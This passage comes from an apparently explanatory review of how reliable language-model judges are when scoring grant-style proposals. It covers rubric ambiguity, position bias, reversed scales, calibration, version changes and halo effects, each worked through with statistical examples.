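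Feuer and colleagues also had judges score criteria in isolation, to test whether asking for everything in one reply caused the problem. The scores changed greatly, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same, so they conclude that the single reply was not the cause. This is weak evidence, because they themselves argue that stable rankings can hide inconsistent verdicts.

In a follow-up, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) ran each judge five times to measure how much its scores varied by chance. They attribute low schematic adherence mainly to the benchmark's design rather than to random failures of a particular judge.

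Whatever the cause, a low R² means readers cannot reconstruct the verdicts by applying one set of weights to the scores. This makes it hard for an applicant to tell whether a higher novelty score would have changed the decision. A high R² is less informative, because a judge could get an R² of 1 by deciding first and then writing scores to match.

### Verdicts that the rubric leaves open

Sometimes the scores alone do not determine a winner, because the result depends on how the criteria are weighted. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers to a question about getting to a campus. Answer A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. Answer B picks one way and uses no more than 12 words. Each answer meets a different two of the four criteria. A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 if the criteria it meets have weights of 0.35 each and the other two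 have 0.15 each, and B wins by the same margin if the weights are swapped.

A judge that picks a winner in such a case has to add a view about which criteria matter more. Pan and colleagues call adding this view without stating it "silent value completion". They propose calculating the result under every weighting the rubric allows and accepting a verdict only if every one gives the same winner.

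Suppose the funder's board agrees only that feasibility should have a weight between 0.3 and 0.5, and novelty and risk between 0.2 and 0.4 each. The proposal with scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6 can then get an overall score anywhere from 0.55 to 0.63. Because the threshold of 0.6 is within that range, the decision doesn't follow from the board's policy. The funder would have to pass the case to a person or make a further choice about the weights.

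Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test how judges handle such cases. It contains 4,200 pairs of answers with known results on five yes-or-no criteria. Under the prompt's rules, an answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer is better on at least one criterion, the judge must label the comparison undetermined. The judge may not invent weights or count which answer wins more criteria.

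Six open-weight models, run without reasoning, received only the results on each criterion, so they didn't have to assess any text. All six were right every time one answer clearly won or the two were equal. Yet on the 1,345 pairs with conflicting criteria, the share of cases in which they picked a winner ranged from 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81% (GLM-4-9B).

Pan and colleagues then swapped the labels A and B. In 577 cases across the models, the judge picked the same answer both times. That answer was always the one that won more criteria, even though the prompt had forbidden choosing that way. Many of the other choices depended on which answer appeared as A.

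Reasoning nearly eliminated the problem when the rule was explicit. In a test of every possible combination of results, three models with reasoning turned on broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgements. GPT-6.1-sol, a stronger model, read the answers themselves and never broke the rule in 400 judgements on conflicting pairs. When the prompt left the trade-off open, the same model picked a winner in 176 of the 400, 119 times without stating what trade-off it had made. The prompts also asked for different output formats, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference.

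A judge can follow the rule and reach a different verdict from people. Pan and colleagues used 23 pairs of answers for which four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted. When told to apply the strict rule, GPT-6.1-sol still picked a winner in 16 of 45 valid replies. In all 16, its own criterion scores did not conflict, so the verdict followed from its scores, but those scores differed from the human ones.

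Whose scores are used also matters when no language model is involved. Pan and colleagues applied the same strict rule to human raters' criterion scores in 2,707 comparisons. The result contradicted a rater's overall preference in 0.6% of cases when the rule used that rater's own scores, and in 28.8% when it used the average scores of the other three raters. A funder can therefore apply its formula correctly and still get decisions its experts would reject, if the scores come from someone else.

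### Decisions and stated confidence

A model's confidence in its own answer is also a signal, and in this case there is a mathematically best way to use it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let models either answer a question or decline. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one cost λ points, and declining earned 0. If c is the probability of being right, answering is worth c − (1 − c)λ on average. This is at least 0 when

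c ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

A model should answer only if it is at least 50% confident when a wrong answer loses 1 point, 91% when it loses 10, and 99% when it loses 100.

Wang and colleagues stated the penalty in the prompt and raised it as high as 100. The ten models they tested almost never declined to answer, and their stated confidence didn't change much. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, GPT-5-mini's decisions matched the rule in only 26% of cases when the penalty was 10 or more. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

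Wang and colleagues then applied the formula to the same confidence figures in code, which improved the results of all ten models. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano's average rose from −0.688 to −0.004, and Gemini-3-Flash's from −0.517 to −0.169. Although the decisions were now consistent with the confidence figures, every model still scored below 0, the score for declining every question, because the figures were too high.

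Models can also misstate the trade-offs behind their decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, separately, for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They then calculated what costs would best explain the decisions. If deferring is not an option, it makes sense to diagnose when the probability is at least

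cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case).

A model that diagnoses a disease only when its estimated probability is above 50% treats a missed case and a false diagnosis as equally bad. If its output scores a missed case as four times as bad, it should diagnose whenever the probability is 20% or higher.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 (in two settings), DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four medical problems. The decisions were fairly consistent, but all the models had trouble describing the weights on bad outcomes that explained those decisions, and trouble adopting different weights given in the prompt. If the funder tells a model to give risk a weight of 0.4, the funder should therefore check whether the model's decisions reflect that weight.

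More recent evidence is more favourable. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, including screening for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. They estimated a single number for a model's degree of belief from its answers to some of the questions, then used that number to predict its other answers. The number explained 60–90% of the variation in those other answers for the most capable models, but much less for weaker ones.

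Smolin and Wilder also found that the probabilities models state are fairly good measures of this estimated belief, especially in capable models. Older results may therefore underestimate how closely current models' decisions follow their numbers. But each decision in their study depended on one uncertain fact, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. A grant decision also requires weighing criteria against each other, and even with an R² of 90%, an individual decision may not follow from its numbers.

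### Formulas compared with experts and models

Psychologists have asked the same question about human experts. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas on matters such as success in training and parole violations. The formulas almost always did as well or better.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes argued that experts are good at choosing which factors to consider but poor at combining them. In the data Dawes examined, formulas with equal weights predicted better than the experts. So did formulas with random weights, as long as each factor counted in the right direction. A formula fitted to an expert's past judgements often predicted better than the expert too, because it applied the same weights every time.

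Feuer and colleagues use a formula of this last kind, a regression fitted to a language model's verdicts. Some of the variation that the regression leaves unexplained may be inconsistency that makes the verdicts worse, and some may be good judgement that the criteria miss. Telling the two apart requires an independent measure of which verdicts were right.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RLIE*, had such a measure. They used six tasks with known answers, such as detecting fake reviews and predicting which of two tweets people would share more. A language model proposes up to ten rules in plain language and applies each to every text, returning +1 or −1 for the two possible answers, or 0 if the rule doesn't apply. A logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then learns a weight for each rule and calculates

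p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + β₁z₁ + … + βₘzₘ)),

where the z values are the model's results for each rule, the β values are the weights and b is a constant. The system answers yes if p is at least 0.5.

Yang and colleagues compared this formula with three prompts that asked a model for the final answer. One gave it the text and the rules, another added the formula's learned weights, and the last also added the formula's answer. Across three models and six tasks, the formula had the highest accuracy, or tied for it, in 15 of 18 comparisons. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the formula averaged 73.5% accuracy over the six tasks. The model itself averaged 70.8% with the text and rules, dropped to 68.6% with the weights added, and reached 71.7% with the formula's answer as well.

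The comparison somewhat favours the formula. Its weights came from labelled examples, and the system had chosen the rules by how well they worked in the formula. The prompts also included the rules but not the model's earlier result for each one, so the model had to apply the rules and combine the results in one step.

The formula also shows when a rule has little or no effect. To predict which headlines attract readers, the system gave a rule about surprise a weight of 0.039, a rule about relatable situations 0.005, and a rule about urgency 0. If these rules were written in a prompt instead, all three would look like reasons for the decision.

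*Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) isolates the combining step more directly. In its system, a language model answers true-or-false questions about a text, and a logic program applies a written rule to the answers. One such rule, from US courts, is that a statement is hearsay if someone made it outside the current hearing and a party offers it to prove that what it asserts is true. In another version, the model answers similar questions and then makes the final decision itself.

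They tested 11 models on three tasks with 94 cases each: identifying hearsay, deciding whether a scientific text applies a method to a task, and deciding whether a statement follows from a clinical trial's eligibility criteria. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of positive answers that are right with the share of positive cases found. The logic program averaged 79.8%. Few-shot prompting, where the model sees a few solved examples and answers directly, reached 75.2%. When the model decided from its own true-or-false answers without a fixed rule for combining them, F1 was 70.1%, lower than when the judgement was not split up.

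The difference was largest for clinical trials, where the models scored 74.5% with the logic program and 54.6% without it. The rule for that task is very simple, and its main condition, whether the statement follows from the criteria, is almost the same as the final question. The models still lost accuracy when they took the last step themselves. On hearsay, the two versions scored nearly the same, at 75.9% and 75.2%. Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that the difficulty there lies in interpreting the text, and a logic program can't correct a wrong interpretation.

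A fixed rule fails when its criteria are not enough to settle the question. Sadowski and Chudziak also tried to identify respiratory infections from symptoms that fit several illnesses. The logic program had an F1 of 0.145, compared with 0.979 for few-shot prompting. The model had extracted the symptoms correctly, but the written criteria did not distinguish the illnesses.

Meehl recognised a related limit. If a formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema this week, but that person has just broken a leg, an expert should overrule the formula. The funder could let a reviewer overrule S in such cases and record the reason. The decision would then no longer follow from the signals, but everyone could see where and why it departed from them.

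A model can also write the rules once and take no part in the individual decisions. Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, did this to predict which company founders would succeed. GPT-5.2 wrote short pieces of code, such as a test for whether a founder had attended a top-50 university and already sold a company or taken one public. Ordinary software ran the rules on 4,500 founders, and a logistic regression combined the results. The same founder always gets the same result, and anyone can rerun the rules and the formula.

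About 9% of the founders succeeded. Among the founders the system picked, 37.5% succeeded, compared with 30.0% of those GPT-4o picked when judging founders directly. Mahesh and colleagues describe this as outperforming GPT-4o, but their system scored 25.0% on F0.5, a measure that also counts the successful founders a system misses, and GPT-4o scored 25.7%. They also selected the rules using all 4,500 founders before testing the formula on parts of the same data, so the results would probably be worse on new founders.

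Because the rules are written down, readers can find other problems. The paper requires each rule to apply to at least 1% of founders, but the listed rule most strongly linked to success, experience in cybersecurity, applies to only 0.38%, or about 17 people.

This approach works because the founders' records are already divided into fields such as degrees, jobs and company sales. The funder could use similar code to check whether a proposal's budget adds up or to count the team's years of experience, but not to score the proposal's feasibility.

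## Whether each number measures what its name says

A formula's result is only as reliable as the scores that go into it. Each score is a measurement, so the funder can check it the way people check other measurements.

Reliability is how consistently a repeated measurement gives the same answer. If the funder sends one proposal to the feasibility module ten times and gets 0.8 nine times and 0.7 once, the module is fairly reliable. If the scores range from 0.6 to 0.9, the decision depends partly on luck, because this proposal needs at least 0.74 to pass.

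A score has construct validity if it measures what it is named after. For example, a feasibility score should fall if an applicant removes the project's only engineer, but should not change if the applicant only improves the prose.

A score is calibrated if its level is right. If the risk score is meant as a probability of failure, about 60% of the projects with a score of 0.6 should fail. For scores that aren't probabilities, researchers usually check whether the judge's scores are at the same level as those of human experts. A calibrated score can still be one that doesn't separate safe projects from risky ones. If 60% of all projects fail, for example, a module that gives every proposal 0.6 is calibrated.

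### Reliable judges can be biased

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgements. Each judge picked the better of two answers. The researchers measured test-retest reliability by repeating comparisons three to five times and calculating agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. They measured position bias by showing each pair in both orders. A judge with no position bias should pick the first answer about half the time.

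Two judges had a reliability above 0.95 and a position bias above 0.10. Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability in the study, 0.992, but the first answer's win rate was 19 percentage points away from 50%. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, it changed its verdict on 37% of pairs when the answers swapped places.

The high reliability came partly from running all the judges at temperature 0, a setting at which a model almost always picks its most probable next token. Severe position bias was also far from universal, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a bias of only 0.004. But repeating the same call won't show a funder whether its judge has severe position bias.

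Norman and colleagues also argue that raw agreement with people makes judges look better than they are, because two raters agree on some cases by chance. Suppose that experts call 90% of proposals feasible and a module independently does the same. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of proposals even if neither has any information about the other's choices. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

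κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the module and the experts agree on 85% of proposals, κ is only (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.17.

On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences, the judges' raw agreement with people was 79–85%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.38–0.51. Chance can't explain the whole gap, though Norman and colleagues attribute it to chance. If the three labels (A, B and tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be a third, and 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Norman and colleagues left the comparisons that people called ties out of the raw figure, which makes the task easier.

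The correction for chance is easier to interpret on JudgeBench, which has no ties. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the correct labels 66% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%, for a kappa of 0.28. The same model ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, so good results on one kind of judgement are weak evidence of good results on another.

### Reversing the numbers on a rubric

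The numbers on a rubric are labels for descriptions. If 5 means "excellent" and 1 means "very poor", swapping the numbers should change the digit a judge returns but not the description it chooses. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven judges on five benchmarks.

Each judge scored every text three times, first with the normal rubric, then with a reversed rubric in which 1 was the best score, and then with the normal rubric again. The rest of the prompt stayed the same. On a five-point scale, the researchers converted a reversed score s to a normal score with 6 − s, so a judge that first gave a 4 should give a 2 under the reversed rubric.

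Some scores would change even if nothing in the prompt did, so the repeated normal run provides a baseline for noise. Kim and colleagues define the deficit as

Δ = A(repeat) − A(reversed),

where A(repeat) is the share of scores that match exactly across the two normal runs, and A(reversed) is the share that match between the normal run and the converted reversed run. These are some of the results for summaries of news articles:

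| Judge | Match on repetition | Match after reversal | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 7.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 2.7 points |

Gemma and GPT-5.4 look about equally good if the baseline is ignored. Measured against the baseline, Gemma's deficit is four times as large as GPT-5.4's, because Gemma's output is almost perfectly repeatable until the numbers change.

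The deficit was above zero in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark and zero in the other. It exceeded 2 percentage points, the margin Kim and colleagues allow for ordinary noise, in 30 combinations, and in 25 of those the whole confidence interval was above zero. When scoring summaries, most judges had their smallest deficit for consistency, which they can check against the original article, and their largest for coherence or relevance. The researchers suggest that criteria are more robust when judges can check them against something external, although safety, which had fairly explicit criteria, was among the most affected.

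An exact match treats a change from 4 to 5 the same as a change from 1 to 5, so these figures measure how often scores changed but not by how much. A scale with 1 as the top score is also unusual and might confuse a judge. A further test with GPT-4o-mini suggests that confusion isn't the full explanation, because the model was nearly as consistent on the reversed scale as on the normal one. It matched its own scores 90% of the time on the normal scale and 87% on the reversed scale, but only 65% across the two.

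The funder made a choice of this kind in the grant formula by asking for risk and entering it as 1 − R, when it could have asked for safety and entered that directly. The two versions are mathematically equivalent, but the audit gives reason to doubt that a model would give a safety score of exactly 0.4 to a proposal it gives a risk score of 0.6.

### Noticing when the text has changed

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests construct validity with two kinds of edits to scientific claims. The judge's verdict should stay the same when an edit changes only the wording or format, but should change when an edit makes the claim go further beyond its evidence. Both kinds are needed because a judge that never changed its score would pass the first test and still be useless. Human annotators decided which edits changed a claim's meaning.

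The researchers tested seven judges in four subject areas. They asked for graded scores and set the cut-offs themselves to compare the judges at similar levels of stability. When the cut-offs were set so that judges ignored at least 90% of the harmless edits, the judges ignored 94.5% of those edits on average but noticed only 31.9% of the edits that mattered.

Judges noticed when a claim had become broader about 12 percentage points more often than when it had become more certain. In a grant proposal, for example, changing "may work in this river basin" to "may work in all river basins" would be easier to notice than changing "may work" to "will work". The edits tested were deliberately small, so judges would probably notice the loss of a project's only engineer more often. But applicants often make small changes to their level of certainty, and a risk module could easily miss them.

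Each signal also needs its own validation. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and judges rated the same 300 samples of model behaviour. The correlation between their ratings was 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference. Showing that one module measures feasibility well would therefore be little evidence that another measures novelty.

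### Replacing the judge

Developers regularly replace a model with a newer version and leave the prompt, formula and threshold alone. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, examined what this does to scores for machine-learning research proposals, a case close to the grant example. They describe the score that version v gives proposal x as

sᵥ(x) = gᵥ(wᵥ · z(x) + bᵥ).

Here z(x) stands for the judge's assessments of qualities such as soundness and novelty, wᵥ for the weight on each, and bᵥ for general leniency or severity. The function gᵥ turns the result into a score. Nobody can observe these parts directly, but a change in each should affect the scores differently. If only bᵥ changes, all the scores move in the same direction and the ranking stays the same. If wᵥ changes, some proposals change rank. If gᵥ becomes too flat, different proposals get the same score.

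Zhang and Yang compared three pairs of versions. The table shows the average change, in standard deviations (SD), the share of the top 30% of proposals that changed, and how much of that change exceeded what rerunning the same version produced.

| Replacement | Average change | Top 30% changed | Beyond rerun noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 SD stricter (could be zero) | 39% | 35 points |
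| Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

Qwen's scores mostly rose together, and much of the change in the top 30% was noise that the funder would have had even without an upgrade. Gemma's average shift was small, but the new version scored the weakest third of proposals 0.80 SD lower and the strongest third 0.43 SD higher, so adding or subtracting a constant can't restore the old scores.

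The new Mistral version gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote reasons specific to each proposal, and the number of defects it listed separated sound proposals from flawed ones better than its predecessor's did (by 0.55 SD, against −0.27 SD). Someone reading only the reasons would have had little reason to suspect a problem. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in scores, and the same version's scores for code reviews did not bunch together in this way, so the failure depended on the combination of model, prompt and task.

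Zhang and Yang also gave both versions of Qwen and of Gemma the same facts about each proposal, in case the differences arose because the newer version knew more. This barely reduced the differences.

Newer judges aren't necessarily more accurate either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges on four datasets, using four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax. The only statistically robust gains in accuracy were between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next size up, on two of the datasets. The newest MiniMax release still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

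### What "risk = 0.6" means

A risk score of 0.6 has a definite meaning only if the funder defines what it measures. For example, the funder could ask the model for the probability that a project will miss its main milestone within three years, and eventually compare the scores with what happened. If the funder asks only for "risk from 0 to 1", a score of 0.6 doesn't correspond to any defined quantity, and there is no reason to think that a project scored 0.6 is twice as risky as one scored 0.3.

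The formula nevertheless treats equal differences in score as equal differences in risk. Suppose the funder replaces every risk score with its square root. The ranking by risk stays the same, but 0.6 becomes 0.77 and the proposal's overall score falls from 0.63 to just under 0.6, so the funder now rejects it. If only the ranking of the risk scores is meaningful, the funder can't use the formula to justify either decision.

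Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, show that a language model judge can rank answers well and still score them much too high or too low. They used 4,501 ratings in which workers scored AI-written answers to tasks from their own occupations. On the nine-point scale, 7 meant just good enough to use without edits. The workers accepted 61.1% of the answers. Across 33 combinations of model and prompt, the model judges accepted between 3.0% and 97.9%.

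Two of the judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and a fine-tuned model, each ranked pairs of answers in the same order as the workers about 60% of the time, but their average scores were 4.4 points apart. A funder choosing between them by ranking accuracy would see no difference, yet one judge would reject nearly everything and the other would accept nearly everything. Only one worker rated each answer, so the workers' own inconsistency may explain some of the disagreement about individual answers, but it is unlikely to explain such large differences in averages.

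When only the ranking is usable, the funder can still use it to decide which proposals people should read first. La Caixa similarly sends the proposals with the lowest model scores to two experts. But the ranking has to come from one version of the model with one prompt, and preferably from proposals scored in the same way at the same time. In one of Lyu and Thompson's comparisons, a judge ordered answers to the same task better when it saw about five of them together, along with some examples, than when it scored them one at a time. But its correlation with the workers' average ratings of whole tasks fell from 0.215 to 0.096. The scores had become closer to rankings within each group, so the best answer in a weak group could score as highly as the best in a strong one.

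A reader who sees "risk = 0.6" in two reports can't assume that the projects are equally risky. The reader can compare the scores only if they came from the same prompt and model version, and there is evidence that the judge applies the scale in the same way to both kinds of project.

### What the usual remedies fix

Developers can describe what each level of a scale means, which researchers call anchoring. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) found that GPT-4o's correlation with human scores was 0.666 when it was given a description of the criteria and levels, and 0.591 when it wasn't. Describing only the top and bottom levels worked about as well as describing all five. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that adding concrete examples to criteria improved agreement with people, but having a model expand the criteria reduced it by 15–20%.

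Anchors reduce disagreement about what a level should mean, but they don't ensure that the judge uses the scale that way. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) reports that judges without access to the correct answers scored known correct answers 3.91 out of 5 on average and known incorrect ones 2.32, both well short of the ends of the scale. Kim and colleagues also found reversal deficits on a benchmark that describes every level.

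Yes-or-no questions avoid some of the problems of a scale. A "yes" to "Does the budget include laboratory costs?" has a clearer meaning than a score of 0.6. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which uses yes-or-no criteria for software designs, judges agreed with human reviewers about as often as the reviewers agreed with each other. But the answer to a question such as "Is the risk acceptable?" still depends on an unstated threshold. If the funder adds up the answers, it also has to decide whether a missing permit counts as much as a late delivery. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists do not always improve judgements.

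Calibrating a model's scores on human labels corrects their average level. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a panel of models scored diagnoses about 1 point lower than experts did on a five-point scale. The researchers used 300 expert scores to fit a curve that converts the panel's scores to the experts' scale without reversing their order, which removed the average difference.

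*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method for correcting the share of cases that a judge accepts. It uses human labels to estimate how often the judge is right about good cases and how often it is right about bad ones. Suppose a module passes 90% of feasible proposals but also 30% of infeasible ones, and passes 60% overall. If x is the true share of feasible proposals, then 0.9x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.6, so x is 50%. This corrects the overall share but doesn't identify which proposals the module got wrong.

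The same limit appears in Lyu and Thompson's results. Calibration almost eliminated the judges' average error, but the best calibrated scores explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings. Calibration also needs enough labels, since in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) rescaling made results worse with fewer than about 40–80 human-rated items.

Changing the judge also means calibrating again. When Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the two versions put 33% of proposals on opposite sides of the threshold, and recalibration reduced this to 19%. For Gemma, where the ranking had changed, every correction Zhang and Yang tried predicted the new scores less accurately than the uncorrected old scores did.

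Averaging over repeated runs reduces random variation. In the study by Yamauchi and colleagues, the mean of five GPT-4o scores had a correlation of 0.666 with human scores, against 0.635 for one run in which the model always picked the most probable token. If each run has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two runs have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of n runs is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

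Averaging five runs cuts the variance by 80% if their errors are unrelated, but by only 4% if the errors have a correlation of 0.95. Yang, Hou and Yang found correlations of 0.94–0.97 between the errors of repeated runs of Qwen3 judges on one benchmark. A majority vote of five runs raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Kim and colleagues averaged a score given on the normal scale with one given on a reversed scale and converted back, to try to reduce the effect of the numbering. This usually improved on a single run, but had no consistent advantage over averaging two runs on the same scale, so the benefit may come mostly from the second run. Using different models can add some independence. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge agreed with its own earlier verdicts 86% of the time, while different judges agreed with each other 76% of the time. But if all the models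 favour applicants from famous universities, their average score will too.

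## Whether the numbers are independent of one another

A famous university's name on a proposal could affect several signals as well as several judges. If it raises the feasibility score, it may also raise the novelty score and lower the risk score. The funder would then have three numbers that mostly reflect one opinion, and the third premise, that the signals are distinct, would be false.

### Real overlap and the halo effect

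Scores for two aspects can be correlated because the aspects themselves are related. Experienced teams tend to propose projects that are both more feasible and less risky, so accurate scores for feasibility and risk will be correlated. Scores can also be correlated because of a halo effect, in which an overall impression makes the scores for separate aspects more similar. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described this effect in human ratings in 1920.

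The difference matters most for unusual proposals. Suppose a sound but unoriginal proposal deserves F = 0.9, N = 0.3 and R = 0.6. Its overall score is 0.45 + 0.09 + 0.08 = 0.62, and the funder accepts it. If a halo effect moves feasibility and novelty halfway towards their average, to 0.75 and 0.45, the overall score falls to 0.59 and the funder rejects the proposal. Real overlap doesn't cause this problem, because an accurate judge would still give this proposal 0.9 and 0.3 even if most feasible proposals were also novel.

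A high correlation between scores doesn't show why they overlap, and human scores overlap heavily too. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, used 140 English essays, mostly by Asian learners, that people had rated overall and on ten aspects. They kept the 12 raters (out of 80) who were consistent on every aspect and adjusted for how strict each was. The adjusted overall scores had rank correlations of 0.993 with complexity, 0.982 with logicality and 0.976 with willingness to communicate. Good writers may be good at most things. But the raters gave each essay its overall score first, so their overall impression may have influenced the other scores. Averaging would not remove this halo effect if the raters shared it.

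When aspects overlap this much, a judge can agree with people on every aspect without distinguishing between them. Bannò and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to score each aspect in a separate call. Its complexity scores had a rank correlation of 0.848 with the human complexity scores, but its overall scores correlated with them more strongly, at 0.927. For willingness to communicate, the correlations were 0.340 for the aspect scores and 0.910 for the overall scores. So if the funder's novelty module agreed with experts on novelty, that would not show that it measures novelty, because a score for general quality might agree with them even more.

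### An audit of essay scores

One way to isolate a halo effect is to estimate each text's overall quality and look at what remains after accounting for it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) did this in an audit with hypotheses and analyses fixed before data collection. Twelve judges each scored all 977 Portuguese essays three times on the five competencies of ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam.

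A statistical model predicted each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency. Suppose it predicts 120 points for grammar and 120 for argument, and a judge gives 160 for both, 40 more than predicted. If a judge's scores often depart from the predictions in the same direction, the judge's impression of the whole essay is probably affecting the individual scores. Residual halo is the average correlation between these departures across pairs of competencies.

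The mean residual halo was 0.264, and individual judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The raw correlations between a judge's scores were higher, at 0.48–0.79, but Sunkavalli notes that these mostly reflect real relationships between the competencies and are not by themselves evidence of a halo effect.

Whether the judges were worse than people depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | Judges | Trained human raters |
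|---|---|---|
| Judges on Portuguese essays, people on two sets of English essays | Mean 0.264 | 0.00–0.07 on one set, 0.26 on the other |
| Both on the first English set | Median 0.19 (0.07–0.36) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Both on the second English set | Median 0.37 (0.27–0.58) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

In the planned comparison, shown in the first row, the judges' mean exceeded the pooled human figure of 0.148 by 0.116, just over the required margin of 0.10. But the judges and the people had scored different essays, in different languages and with different rubrics. Sunkavalli then had 11 judges score the same English essays as the people, and the result reversed. On both sets, no judge had a higher figure than the more halo-prone of the two human raters.

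The same people's residual halo also rose, from 0.00–0.26 when the statistical model included only human scores to 0.36–0.59 when it also included the judges' scores. This may be because 11 judges and only two people then determined the estimate of each essay's quality. A person who disagreed with the judges about a whole essay would differ from the model's predictions in the same direction on every aspect, which looks like a halo effect. Sunkavalli considers the comparison with people unresolved, partly because the second test came after the result of the first was known.

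### Texts that are good in some ways and bad in others

Another approach is to check whether judges do worse on texts of uneven quality, where a halo effect should do the most damage. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, turn this into a measure called CorrGap. For the funder's feasibility module, it would work as follows:

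1. Take all the proposals that experts gave the same feasibility score, such as 0.8.
2. Put the half whose other expert scores differ most from their feasibility into an uneven group, and the rest into an even group. Scores are compared by percentile, with low risk counting as good.
3. Do the same for every other feasibility score and combine the groups.
4. Calculate the correlation between the module's scores and the experts' scores in each group.

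CorrGap is the absolute difference between the two correlations:

CorrGap = |r(even) − r(uneven)|.

If the correlation is 0.6 for even proposals and 0.4 for uneven ones, CorrGap is 0.2, or 20 points. Splitting the proposals separately at each feasibility score gives both groups a similar mix of scores. Otherwise, one group might have a lower correlation just because its scores covered a narrower range.

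To validate the measure, CorrGap, Li and Chaturvedi applied it to FactScore, which breaks a summary into small factual claims and checks each against the source article. Poor style should hardly affect such a check. FactScore's CorrGap was 5.0–5.9 points with three different models, which is compatible with chance. When the same models wrote out their reasoning and then rated factual consistency, CorrGap was 12.0–22.4 points and statistically significant.

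They then tested ten models with up to three scoring methods on news summaries, conversations, stories and summaries of reviews. The average CorrGap for each combination of model and method was between 11.9 and 21.7 points, and every combination had a significant gap on some aspects. Wherever the gap was significant, the judge did worse on the uneven texts. On news summaries, all four aspects had significant gaps in 22 of the 24 combinations. Larger models generally agreed with people more, but they didn't reliably have smaller gaps.

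Errors in the human scores could also produce a gap, since a text may look uneven only because someone misjudged one aspect. Li and Chaturvedi found that annotators agreed with each other about equally often in both groups, which counts against this explanation but can't rule out a bias that all the annotators share. A judge's agreement with humans also depends on who the annotators are. On the same collection of news summaries, *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) found that one judge's scores correlated at 0.43–0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03–0.07 with those of five crowdworkers.

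Judges can still tell aspects apart to some extent. Bannò and colleagues put the scores for all aspects of an essay on a common scale, compared each with the essay's own average, and tested whether judges could find the unusually weak aspects. On a measure that gives extra weight to avoiding false alarms, GPT-4.1 scored 33.7 and a single human rater scored 31.4, while guessing would score about 12. People did better than GPT-4.1 at finding unusually strong aspects, scoring 34.6 against 32.0. These figures use the best cut-off for each aspect, so they are somewhat optimistic for both people and GPT-4.1.

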